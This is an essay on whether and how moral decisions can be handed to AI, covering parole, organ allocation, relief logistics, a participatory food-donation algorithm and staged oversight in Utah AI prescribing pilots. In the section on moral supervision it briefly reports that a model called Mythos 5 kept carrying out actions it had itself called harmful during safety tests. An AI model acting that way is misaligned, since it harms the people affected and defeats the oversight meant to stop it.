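Some philosophers doubt that anyone ever deserves blame, even when no machine is involved. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso reject basic desert, the idea that a person can deserve blame simply because she knowingly did wrong, regardless of whether blaming her does any good. If they are right, a gap in this kind of responsibility does not deprive us of anything we were entitled to.

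Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, takes up the sceptics' criticisms without relying on their theories of free will. Other philosophers value blame because it deters wrongdoing, makes people more sensitive to moral reasons or lets victims protest. Gogoshin argues that blaming people also does harm, and that AI doesn't threaten the benefits worth keeping. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, see much of the argument about gaps as continuing older disputes, particularly over how much attitudes such as resentment matter.

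Gogoshin notes that the sceptics' objections to desert don't affect forward-looking responsibility or some forms of answerability. The hospital's board would still have a duty to buy enough ventilators, and the older patient's family could still ask why it hadn't.

It also helps Danaher less than one might expect. If the doctor never deserved blame, her colleagues could stop blaming her and let her go on choosing. Danaher could reply that she would still feel guilty, whatever philosophers told her. But then his case for the machine depends on whether she would feel less guilty watching it choose.

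## The objection that some decisions must be made by a person

Some people think that a person must make certain decisions, such as whether a prisoner goes free. They would object to letting software make them even if it decided as well as the best human judge and somebody was ready to take responsibility for everything it did.

Three cases help test this objection. A parole board decides whether to release a man who has served 12 years of a 20-year sentence. A national scheme chooses which of several hundred patients to offer the next liver. The relief depot decides whether to send its only truck to the camp or the hamlet. Each decision can deprive someone of years of life, but only the parole board has to judge the person in front of it.

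### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was alarmed that its users thought it was intelligent. In a 1976 book he argued that computers should never make important decisions, even if artificial intelligence proves possible. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, a calculation that people can ultimately program, from choosing, which comes from judgement and can also take account of things like emotions. In his terms, a computer could decide a parole case by calculation, but without the judgement that choosing requires.

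Weizenbaum accepted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in court cases or psychiatry. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also objected, more mildly, that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. Only the stronger objection would still apply if engineers found a way to make computers wise, but it needs more of an argument.

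Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that a computer's competence is an empirical question. Weizenbaum thought computers would always be outsiders to human affairs, but Moor argued that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence. A visiting doctor may treat a remote community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be good at treating infections even though it never has one.

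Moor also explains how to test competence. If a decision is clearly right or wrong, like a bet on a horse, the record of results is enough. If the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, we have to look at the justifications. Moor's example is MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. Experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

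Parole involves both kinds of standard. Whether a prisoner will reoffend has a definite answer, although the board learns it only for those it releases. No later event will settle whether 12 years is enough for what he did, so a computer would have to give persuasive reasons for its answer.

The only decisions Moor would always reserve for people are those about our basic goals and values, and the priorities among them, because we would have no further standard for checking a computer's answers. He thinks this restricts computers very little, since people rarely change their basic goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that the restriction is impossible to keep because values are intertwined with computer decision-making.

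The relief truck example suggests that Moor's restriction can be followed but covers more decisions than he expected. Choosing *w*, the weight on severe hunger, means setting a priority among values. The manager follows the restriction if she chooses *w* herself, but breaks it if she tells a language model to help whoever needs it most, because the model then chooses *w*.

Moor judges decision-makers by whether they promote our values, so he can't use his tests to answer someone who thinks the prisoner has a claim to a human judge even if a computer would decide well. Moor could count being judged by a person among our basic values, but someone would have to explain why it belongs there.

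### Judging well and acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to explain why a person must make some decisions. Their first argument, set out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), is that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because that would require someone to reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles, and nobody can.

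Those who claim that nobody can write a complete moral code rely partly on John McDowell, who argued that however carefully people draw one up, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. For example, a parole rule might count dropping out of a training course against a prisoner who left because the classes clashed with the only hour when he could phone his dying mother. The parole board could add an exception for him, but it wouldn't cover the next unforeseen case.

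The other premise is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone writing down the principles. Language models learn in roughly this way, and many would identify why the phone call matters. Purves and his co-authors could reply that judgement also takes consciousness or moral imagination, which they doubt a machine could have. But a machine without judgement might still do better. In the blog's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with none does so 5% of the time.

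The argument also proves less about allocating livers than about decisions on prisoners. The UK scheme ranks patients by a formula, and would still do so if clerks calculated the scores by hand. If no formula can capture moral judgement, that is an objection to using a formula at all, whether a person or a machine calculates the scores.

Purves and his co-authors have a second argument, which applies even when the machine picks the right target. They think a soldier should act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who fights in a just war and kills only people he is permitted to kill, but out of hatred. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys the rules although moral reasons don't move him. We would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and they think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. They don't call for an absolute ban, because a large enough improvement in results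 could outweigh this objection.

Some of our unease about the sociopath may be a fear that he will break the rules when nobody is watching. It is less clear how much unease would remain if we were certain he wouldn't, and the answer seems to depend on the decision. Suppose a parole board member votes to release a prisoner because she wants to get to lunch. He gets the right result, but she has treated him with contempt. If the dispatcher sends the truck up the valley because she enjoys the drive, the clinic gets its insulin and has little to complain about, though the agency should worry that she might choose badly next week. The board's decision is partly a verdict on what the prisoner did and who he has become, whereas sending the truck to the camp doesn't pass judgment on the hamlet.

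The people who set up the machine can also have the right reasons. If the manager chooses *w* because she cares about people who are starving, the planner carries out a choice she made for good reasons. This argument is weaker in the prisoner's case, because whoever wrote the parole rule had never heard of him.

### Whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that moral decisions belong to particular people in a way that other decisions don't. In his main example, Adam's father is in a coma. He will probably live another ten years, in poorer health, if he gets further treatment, but without it he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its suggestion and sleeps well that night.

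Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Yet nobody would criticise Brian for using an app to calculate mortgage interest, or Charles for letting a mechanic diagnose his car's fault. Anyone competent could solve those problems for them, but Adam's problem is his own. If he later feels remorse, it will be about what he decided, not how the app reached its advice.

Sparrow believes that moral questions have right and wrong answers, but he argues that the app would lack moral authority even if it answered them correctly. We take some people's advice seriously because of how they have lived and because they stand behind what they say. Words that are profound when they say them can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow struggles to imagine one that could feel remorse. He concludes that a machine's decisions are never decisions for the machine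 itself, and that the moral choices fall to the people who design and use it.

This argument is persuasive about Adam, but in large part because the patient is his father. Public officials are supposed to be replaceable. If the choice of who got a liver depended on the life history of the coordinator on duty, patients would be right to object. Like Charles with his mechanic, they want the answer any competent person would have given. A parole board is harder to classify. Two boards ought to treat the same prisoner alike, but their members also have to judge whether his remorse is sincere, and having felt remorse themselves may help them do that.

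### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, starts from the person whose life the decision will change. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We owe everyone what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is the respect due to people simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, and the decision-maker's role carries duties to that person, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
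3. An AI system can't bear the moral weight, because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. Someone who merely reports the system's output doesn't bear it either.
5. So leaving such a decision to AI denies the person respect, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

The judge no longer treats the sentence as her own. This problem differs from the responsibility gap because everyone knows who the judge is, and it can arise even when nothing has gone wrong. Susienka considers the reply that software would treat all defendants as equals by putting them through the same process. She answers that it would treat them the same, but no one would have recognised any of them as a person in a vulnerable position.

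Susienka also complains that software judges people by facts such as their postcode, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This is too strong. If a doctor says that nine in ten patients like you survive, you have learned something about your own chances, and human parole boards also rely on what earlier prisoners did. The argument is better without this claim, since it is mainly about who endorses the decision, not the evidence behind it.

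According to Susienka, delegation also diminishes the people who would otherwise decide. A judge who has to sentence the man in front of her may begin to doubt the law that requires the sentence, and a society needs people who have such doubts. Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on citizens' sense of "effective responsibility" for how they live together. People who leave the hard decisions to machines may stop feeling that the results have anything to do with them.

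The philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a more specific danger, which she calls moral deskilling. Moral judgement develops through practice, so people who stop making moral decisions may get worse at them. Suppose a parole officer handles 100 hearings a year. If software takes over 95% of them, the officer is left with five, and a new officer needs 20 years to get the experience that one year used to provide. Officers could practise on old files, but those decisions wouldn't affect anyone's freedom.

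How fast moral skill fades is an empirical question. Even if it fades quickly, delegating any one hearing does almost no harm, so the worry is a reason to keep a share of the cases for people, but it doesn't identify any case that a machine must never decide. Writing good rules for the software also takes moral skill and may develop it. The worry also applies to the depot. If an earthquake cuts off the planner's data, the dispatcher will have to plan the trips herself, perhaps after five years of only watching the screen.

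Susienka limits the argument to high-stakes decisions by people such as judges, doctors and citizens, whose roles give them duties to those affected. She sets aside weapons and self-driving cars, where there is often no time for a person to take over. She defends a moral right, independent of the law, to a human decision in at least some of the remaining cases. She wants public debate to settle which cases the right covers, and expects them to involve liberty, health and relationships. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, provided that people admit what they are giving up.

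Susienka would also let people choose an AI judge, for example because courts in their country have a history of bias against people like them. So the right seems to be one that its holder can waive. But her argument about the decider is harder to reconcile with a waiver, because a judge loses practice whether or not the defendant agreed to the software.

The parole hearing meets all her conditions. The liver queue meets only some of them. The stakes are as high, and doctors have duties to their patients, but a patient's own doctor doesn't do the ranking, and a donated liver doesn't keep for long. The truck case fits them even less well, since the dispatcher has never met the people in the hamlet and has only until dark.

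### Fifteen minutes with a person

Many public bodies don't offer the attention that Susienka describes. A parole board that hears 24 cases in a six-hour day has at most 15 minutes for each. When a tired official decides a case and sends a standard letter, a person has made the decision, but it is doubtful that anyone has borne its weight. Susienka can reply that this is a reason to improve the board, and that turning to machines would mean giving up on people. But delegation could also help the board improve by giving it more time. If software approved the 18 releases that nobody would dispute, the board would have an hour for each of the other six prisoners.

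*AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) argues that most objections to letting AI make decisions about people rest on human-centred assumptions rather than evidence about the quality of the decisions. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that people judge better, but it doesn't apply to Susienka, who grants that the software may decide just as well. Her argument is more vulnerable to evidence about how much thought officials give to each case.

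Some people would prefer a fairer result to a human decision-maker. Suppose the parole board wrongly refuses 12 out of every 100 prisoners who ought to go free, while software wrongly refuses six. A prisoner could reasonably choose the software, and it would be strange to make him face twice the risk for the sake of his dignity. Others would choose the board. People interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw AI as poorly suited to complex moral judgements, though a 2021 poll that Susienka cites found that more than half of Europeans would support replacing some legislators with AI. If preferences differ this much, perhaps the prisoner should be allowed to choose.

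### Setting the rule and delivering the news

It might be enough for people to make the rule and deliver the decision, while software handles only the steps between. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) distinguishes original decisions, which take independent thought, from derivative ones, which apply an earlier decision. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when enforcing them. Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions if these trace back to a person who is willing to take responsibility, but would reserve original decisions for moral agents, because someone who suffers serious harm should be able to confront the wrongdoer face to face.

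In Alrawashdeh's example, a young woman with chest pain arrives at a hospital. The guidelines treat women of her age as low-risk, so the nurse puts her near the end of the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible and the nurse isn't.

Alrawashdeh classes judges' decisions as derivative, since judges apply laws that others made. On that view a computer could sentence people, which is what Susienka wants to prevent. But Alrawashdeh admits that the distinction is not always clear. For example, if the law requires a parole board to release anyone who is "no longer a danger", the board still has to decide how much risk is too much, which is closer to making a rule than to applying one.

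In the parole case, Susienka would object even to a precise rule, because nobody who knew the prisoner had the power to decide. The legislators who wrote the rule knew nothing about him, and the official who tells him the result had no say in it. Susienka doubts that letting the official overrule the software would help much, because officials would be under pressure to accept its results.

The same division of labour looks much better at the depot. The manager sets *w*, knowing that places like the hamlet will sometimes go without, and she can phone the clinic herself when that happens. She doesn't need to know the patients' characters or histories to treat them properly, because the decision doesn't depend on either.

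### Queues and deliveries

Allocation is impersonal when it compares claims without judging the people who make them. A right to a human decision suits such cases poorly, partly because there may be little time, but also because the claims must be ranked together. A prisoner can ask for a human hearing without changing anyone else's, but patients waiting for the same liver all need the same procedure. If a committee assessed some of them and software ranked the rest, someone would still have to merge the two lists.

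The demand for right reasons and Sparrow's point about moral authority are also much weaker here, as long as people have chosen the priorities. Moor and Alrawashdeh both set that condition, and it applies fully to liver allocation and to trucks. It is easy to break by accident, as the developers of the UK's liver score did when they set its five-year cap. In Alrawashdeh's terms, setting the cap was an original decision, though nobody treated it as one.

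Susienka's objection applies again when a patient's place in a queue depends on a judgment of her conduct. If a scheme moves her down the list because she used to drink, she has a strong claim to have a person hear that she has been sober for six years. A patient whom the hospital wants to remove from the list has a similar claim, because that decision is about him alone.

The hamlet may eventually have one too. On any single day, the planner can send the truck to the camp without slighting anybody. But if it has passed over the hamlet for ten weeks in a row, the people there can fairly ask the manager to drive up the valley and see how they are living, even if each plan was right.

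## Ways for people and machines to share a decision

When the manager drives up the valley to see the hamlet, she reviews one unusual case herself, while the software still does the planning. Many arrangements combine human and machine work like this, and people can divide a decision by stage, by case or both.

The stages of a decision are setting the values, producing the options, choosing among them and reviewing the result. At the relief depot, the manager might choose *w*, the weight on severe hunger. The software would produce several plans, the dispatcher would pick one, and the agency would review the records each month. In kidney exchange, the software has to produce the options and choose among them, because there are too many matchings for anyone to read.

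When decisions are divided by case, the software settles routine trips alone and passes the exceptions to a person. For example, any plan that leaves a settlement unserved for a third week might go to the manager. If that happens to 4 plans out of 60 a month, she can spend an hour on each. But someone has to define what counts as an exception, and the software handles any case the definition misses as routine. The clinic whose shelves looked full on the dispatcher's screen wouldn't have triggered this rule.

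### A food charity in Pittsburgh

The charity 412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. Volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations, and a dispatcher decides which of them gets each donation. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, report that dispatchers made many of these decisions for convenience, sending food to organisations they happened to remember or that usually answered the phone. Later, 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations, and each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place on a busy day.

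The charity wanted software to help, but its staff weren't sure what goal to give it. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers a long drive, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest recipients would get less. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had the people involved settle this trade-off. They began with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, which took place over a year.

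In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each time choosing which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area they served, how many clients they had and how long ago they had last received food.

The researchers then fitted a model to each participant's answers. It assumes that participant *i* attaches a utility to every recipient, and that the average utility is a weighted sum of the factors:

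$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{T} x$$

Here *x* is the list of the recipient's factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β<sub>i</sub>* is the list of weights the participant gives them. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the model treats the utility they act on at a given moment as a random draw from a bell curve centred on *μ<sub>i</sub>(x)*. The software looks for the weights that best fit the participant's choices.

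Suppose the weights for one volunteer come out as follows, ignoring the other five factors.

| | Weight | Pantry X | Pantry Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Travel time | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Time since last donation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average utility | | 1.35 | 0.70 |

Pantry X scores higher although it is further away. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts she would choose X about 68% of the time. If she minded driving more and her weight on travel time were −4, Y would score higher, with 0.45 to X's 0.10.

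Participants also wrote their own rule by giving points to the factors. They then saw both models as graphs, without being told which was which, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new questions, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of people's answers, and the written rules predicted 78%.

The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his written rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, while the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions. This is reasonable, because a model that predicts his answers well will also repeat any mistakes in them.

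### Adding up the rankings

For each donation, the software uses each participant's model to rank all the available recipients. It combines the rankings by the Borda count, a voting method in which a recipient in place *k* out of *m* gets *m* − *k* points from each vote. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

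Suppose three pantries are open, and everyone within each group agrees on how to rank them. Staff and donors prefer the near pantry, then the middle one, then the far one. Recipient organisations and volunteers prefer the middle one, then the far one, then the near one.

| | Votes | Near pantry | Middle pantry | Far pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and donors | 57 | 2 points each | 1 | 0 |
| Recipients and volunteers | 43 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
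| Total | 100 | 114 | 143 | 43 |

The middle pantry wins, although 57 of the 100 votes rank the near one higher. The Borda count tends to favour an option that everyone finds acceptable, which seems good for a charity that depends on all four groups. But if the far pantry is closed that day, the near pantry beats the middle one by 57 to 43. The choice between those two would then depend on whether the far pantry is open, which is hard to justify.

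The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients, and she chooses where to send the food. For each recipient, she sees its score, how each group ranked it on average and the factors on which it stands out. Nearly all the participants liked leaving the choice to her, because a dispatcher may know things that aren't in the data, such as who makes peach pies.

Conitzer's warning about shortlists applies less here than it did to the hospital committee, because the software draws up this list using values people chose beforehand. Even so, the list of twelve often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those choices too.

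### A test on five months of donations

Lee and colleagues ran the software on 1,760 donations that the charity had received in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
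| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The software spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. The evenness didn't depend on anyone's moral views, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. It mostly requires a system that keeps track of every recipient on the list. The participants' models made more difference to the poverty rate, because random choice would only reflect the mix of recipients, as the dispatchers' choices roughly did.

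The comparison may be unfair to the dispatchers. The software ruled out recipients that didn't take that type of food or weren't open for long enough, but some of those it picked might have turned the food down. A dispatcher who kept calling the same pantry may have known that someone there would answer. The test also left out the final choice, which dispatchers are supposed to make from the twelve names on the screen. If they kept picking familiar ones, some of the improvement would disappear.

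### Whose preferences count

Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food had no vote because the charity had no contact details for them, and most wouldn't know how the food reached them. Staff at the recipient organisations were meant to represent these people's interests. The factors came from earlier interviews, in which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had spoken to five food pantry clients for about 15 minutes each while the clients waited in line. All but one of the participants in the later study were white, and those who answered a survey had an average household income of $65,700.

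When each group's votes were divided among its members, each of the three staff members had about 15 votes and each of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3. The participants favoured the staff because the staff run the operation and know it best. That is a good reason to trust them about which trips are practical, but it doesn't show that they know better than a pantry worker how much poverty should matter.

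The software also kept using the models of the eight people who had dropped out. None of them had reached the session where participants checked their models, so the software might be voting on their behalf in ways they would reject.

### Answers that depend on the question

Even those who stayed gave different answers depending on how the researchers asked. When one staff member compared options, she put the most weight on practical matters such as travel time, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a rule, she favoured recipients in poor areas. She eventually chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she thought the practical factors mattered most, although the written rule appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond her usual thinking. For one volunteer, the fitted model predicted only 56% of new answers, barely better than chance, while the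 written rule predicted 80%.

Letting people see both models and choose between them is a sensible response, but their choice may not reflect a settled view. For many participants, the fitted model was also the one they had made last, so they may have chosen it because it matched what they were thinking that day.

The form of the question also mattered in the 2026 kidney experiments by Hosseini and colleagues. People and language models gave similar ratings of patients' responsibility, but their other answers differed.

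### When most people are wrong

A vote can also reproduce a mistake that most voters share. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because it works well even with noisy estimates of people's preferences. That helps when a model estimates someone's preferences incorrectly, but not when the person's own judgment is wrong.

If 15 people judge a question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, that figure falls to about 21%. The charity's staff shared the misconception that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' own models varied widely. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained. If staff gave travel time a high weight for the volunteers' sake, they were using 46 votes to protect people who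 could express their own preferences.

Some preferences shouldn't count even if most people hold them. The researchers left out recipients' addresses and types because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and so invite prejudice. This limits what a majority can do, but the researchers chose the limit.

They also thought it virtually impossible for anyone to benefit from dishonest answers, because one person's model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too confident, since a pantry with 900 clients will still be large next month, and its manager would gain a little on every donation by claiming that size matters most. With 3 votes out of 100, the gain would be small unless managers of other large pantries did the same.

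The study shows that participation can work on this scale, but there is little evidence about its effects more generally. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), who include the lead researcher on the Pittsburgh project, see limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. They also warn of "pseudo-participation", in which an agency consults people without giving them real influence.

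### Estimating how many people are in a camp

People can also contribute facts instead of preferences. In *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, Dekker and colleagues describe a tool that estimates refugee camp populations so that agencies can manage deliveries of emergency supplies. Knowledge from the field led to changes during data selection, training and adoption. Users could understand the estimates and used discretion in interpreting them.

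The Pittsburgh participants were mostly deciding how much poverty or distance should matter, a question with no factual answer. The number of people in a camp is a fact, so it would be a mistake to settle it by dividing the votes among aid workers, donors and drivers. A worker who knows that several families share each tent should change the estimate even if everyone else disagrees.

Mistakes about the number still have moral consequences. If 10,000 people live in a camp and the tool estimates 8,000, an agency that trusts it will send a fifth less water than they need. Someone therefore has to decide how to handle uncertainty, for instance whether to supply enough for the highest plausible number and leave less for other camps. Field knowledge alone can't settle that question, because it depends on values. Dekker and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the tool led to better services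 for the camps.

### Tracking and tracing

Many writers want people to keep "meaningful human control" over machines. Lang and colleagues summarise an account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must follow human interests, or more broadly the relevant human reasons. Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace that behaviour back to humans who understand how the system works and why it matters morally.

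One way to test for tracking is to change a relevant fact and see whether the result changes. If the poverty rate in a pantry's area rises, the Pittsburgh software will generally rank the pantry higher. If the pantry's freezer breaks, the ranking stays the same because freezers aren't among the eight factors. A dispatcher who knows about the freezer can send the meat elsewhere, so the dispatcher and the software together can meet the tracking condition even though the software alone can't.

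The charity is well placed to meet the tracing condition. If a pantry goes without food for two months, staff can see how each group's models ranked it and which factors counted against it. Sarah Meredith's doctors could not do this with the UK's liver score. But the charity could lose this advantage as its staff change. If a new dispatcher thinks the score measures only need, when it also reflects convenience, she doesn't understand what she is approving.

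Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and approval doesn't guarantee that either is met. A dispatcher who places 100 donations in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. If she always clicks on the first name listed, she adds nothing to the software's tracking. How well people supervise machines in practice is a separate question.

A system can also meet one condition and fail the other. The depot's planner dropped the clinic's insulin order because it couldn't read the nurse's note, so it failed to track the most important reason. People could still trace the failure to the depot's engineer, who understood the planner well.

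### Noticing that a decision is a moral one

Someone also has to notice that a moral decision has come up. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, treat this as a separate task, which they call moral supervision. They describe four "team design patterns", or reusable ways of dividing the work, and illustrate them with a surveillance drone and a surgical robot. The patterns for the surgical robot are as follows.

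| Pattern | Who notices the moral decision | Who makes it | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision-maker | The surgeon, who also supervises the robot's other work | The surgeon | She may have too much to watch, or so little that her attention drifts |
| Supported | The surgeon, who watches only for moral questions | The surgeon, after the robot explains the situation | The explanation may bias her |
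| Coactive | The robot, which calls a surgeon on standby | The surgeon and the robot together | The handover may take too long |
| Autonomous | The robot | The robot, using values that people gave it beforehand | People's values may be hard to capture, and they change |

In one example, a surgeon steps in to correct a complication during an operation. The correction might leave the patient with a lower quality of life than he had said he would accept. Under the supported pattern, the robot reminds the surgeon of the patient's decision and explains how each option would affect him. Without the reminder, she might fix the complication on instinct. Under the coactive pattern, she has been doing something else and must first find out what is happening, which is a serious problem if the patient is bleeding.

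Van der Waa and colleagues were too pessimistic about narrow tasks when, in 2020, they considered the autonomous pattern impossible with existing technology. The Pittsburgh software already ranked recipients using values that people had given it, and it would have fitted the pattern fairly well if the charity had removed the dispatcher.

If a surgeon misses a moral decision under either of the first two patterns, the robot in effect makes it for her. The coactive pattern instead relies on the machine to notice the decision and stop. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 carried on with actions it had called harmful, which suggests that noticing and stopping are different abilities.

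### Handing over in stages

An organisation can start by checking every decision the machine makes, then check fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. These aren't allocation decisions, because treatments such as acne cream aren't scarce, but an agency could delegate allocation decisions to a machine in the same gradual way.

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

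If the system has a fault that affects one patient in 200, there is a 39% chance that it will affect at least one of the first 100 patients, and a 92% chance that it will affect at least one of the first 500. The physician will probably see the fault at some point, but more likely after a patient has received the wrong cream. That may be acceptable for acne, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that doesn't suit them. It would work poorly for the relief depot, where reviewing yesterday's trips can't undo the hamlet's lost afternoon. The depot would do better to run the planner alongside the dispatcher for a few months before letting it send any trucks.

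It also matters whether the organisation counts checks by patient or by drug class. In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a check on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. If each patient renews one drug, checking 250 patients covers little more than one renewal per drug on average, so a problem with a rarely used medicine could easily be missed, and counting by drug class protects against this much better.

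Someone must also decide when to loosen the checks, and doctors in Utah objected to being left out. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions put the incidents so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These early results are reassuring, but they don't address the board's complaint about who got to weigh the risks before the pilot began.

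### Accepting responsibility in advance

Nolla accepted some responsibility before it treated anyone. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. The agreement also prohibits Nolla from using its terms of use to exclude its legal liability for harm that results from the AI's outputs.

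Lang and colleagues want something similar for medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, though they are concerned more with moral responsibility than legal liability. Drawing on Kiener, they argue that developers, clinicians and hospitals can take on responsibility that nobody yet has by declaring that they accept it. They can accept most of this responsibility before anything goes wrong, but they can apologise only afterwards.

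Accepting responsibility creates forward-looking responsibility, in the way that a promise creates a duty. It can also create liability, but not blameworthiness, and on Kiener's account the people involved are already answerable. If a patient has a reaction that no reasonable check would have predicted, the company may have to explain and pay, but signing to accept responsibility doesn't make the reaction a wrong.

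Accepting a duty also doesn't give developers the knowledge they need to fulfil it. They can't know which patients an opaque system will fail, so they would do better to promise things they can do, such as testing the system on rashes that look like acne, publishing its error rate and withdrawing it if the rate rises above a fixed limit.

Accepting responsibility can still lead to blame, because people can break promises like these. If Nolla stopped monitoring its system and a patient suffered harm that monitoring would have prevented, Nolla would be to blame for neglecting a task it had agreed to do.

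The Pittsburgh participants said they felt responsible when they compared recipients and assigned scores. But someone who spent an hour choosing between invented pantries and then dropped out hasn't agreed to answer for every later donation, and she can't change the weights when a real pantry receives nothing. The charity's staff can change them, so a promise from them to check the results every month would be worth more than her feeling of responsibility.

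## What people do when they delegate to machines or supervise them

Experiments cast some doubt on three assumptions behind arrangements for sharing decisions with software: that people check the software properly, that they give it honest instructions, and that outsiders can tell afterwards who was at fault. A promise to check software every month, for example, achieves little if the person checking it approves whatever is on the screen.

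### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

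| How the participant reports the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reports them in person | About 95% |
| Tells the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chooses one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These figures come from an experiment with 597 people who had no choice about delegating. In another experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty fell in much the same way.

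To cheat by writing rules, a participant has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, whereas with the dial she only has to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues think this difference matters because people avoid cheating partly to avoid seeing themselves as cheats, and a vague instruction lets them profit without explicitly asking for a false report. The result held when the researchers relabelled the dial to say how far the machine should prioritise profit, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain it.

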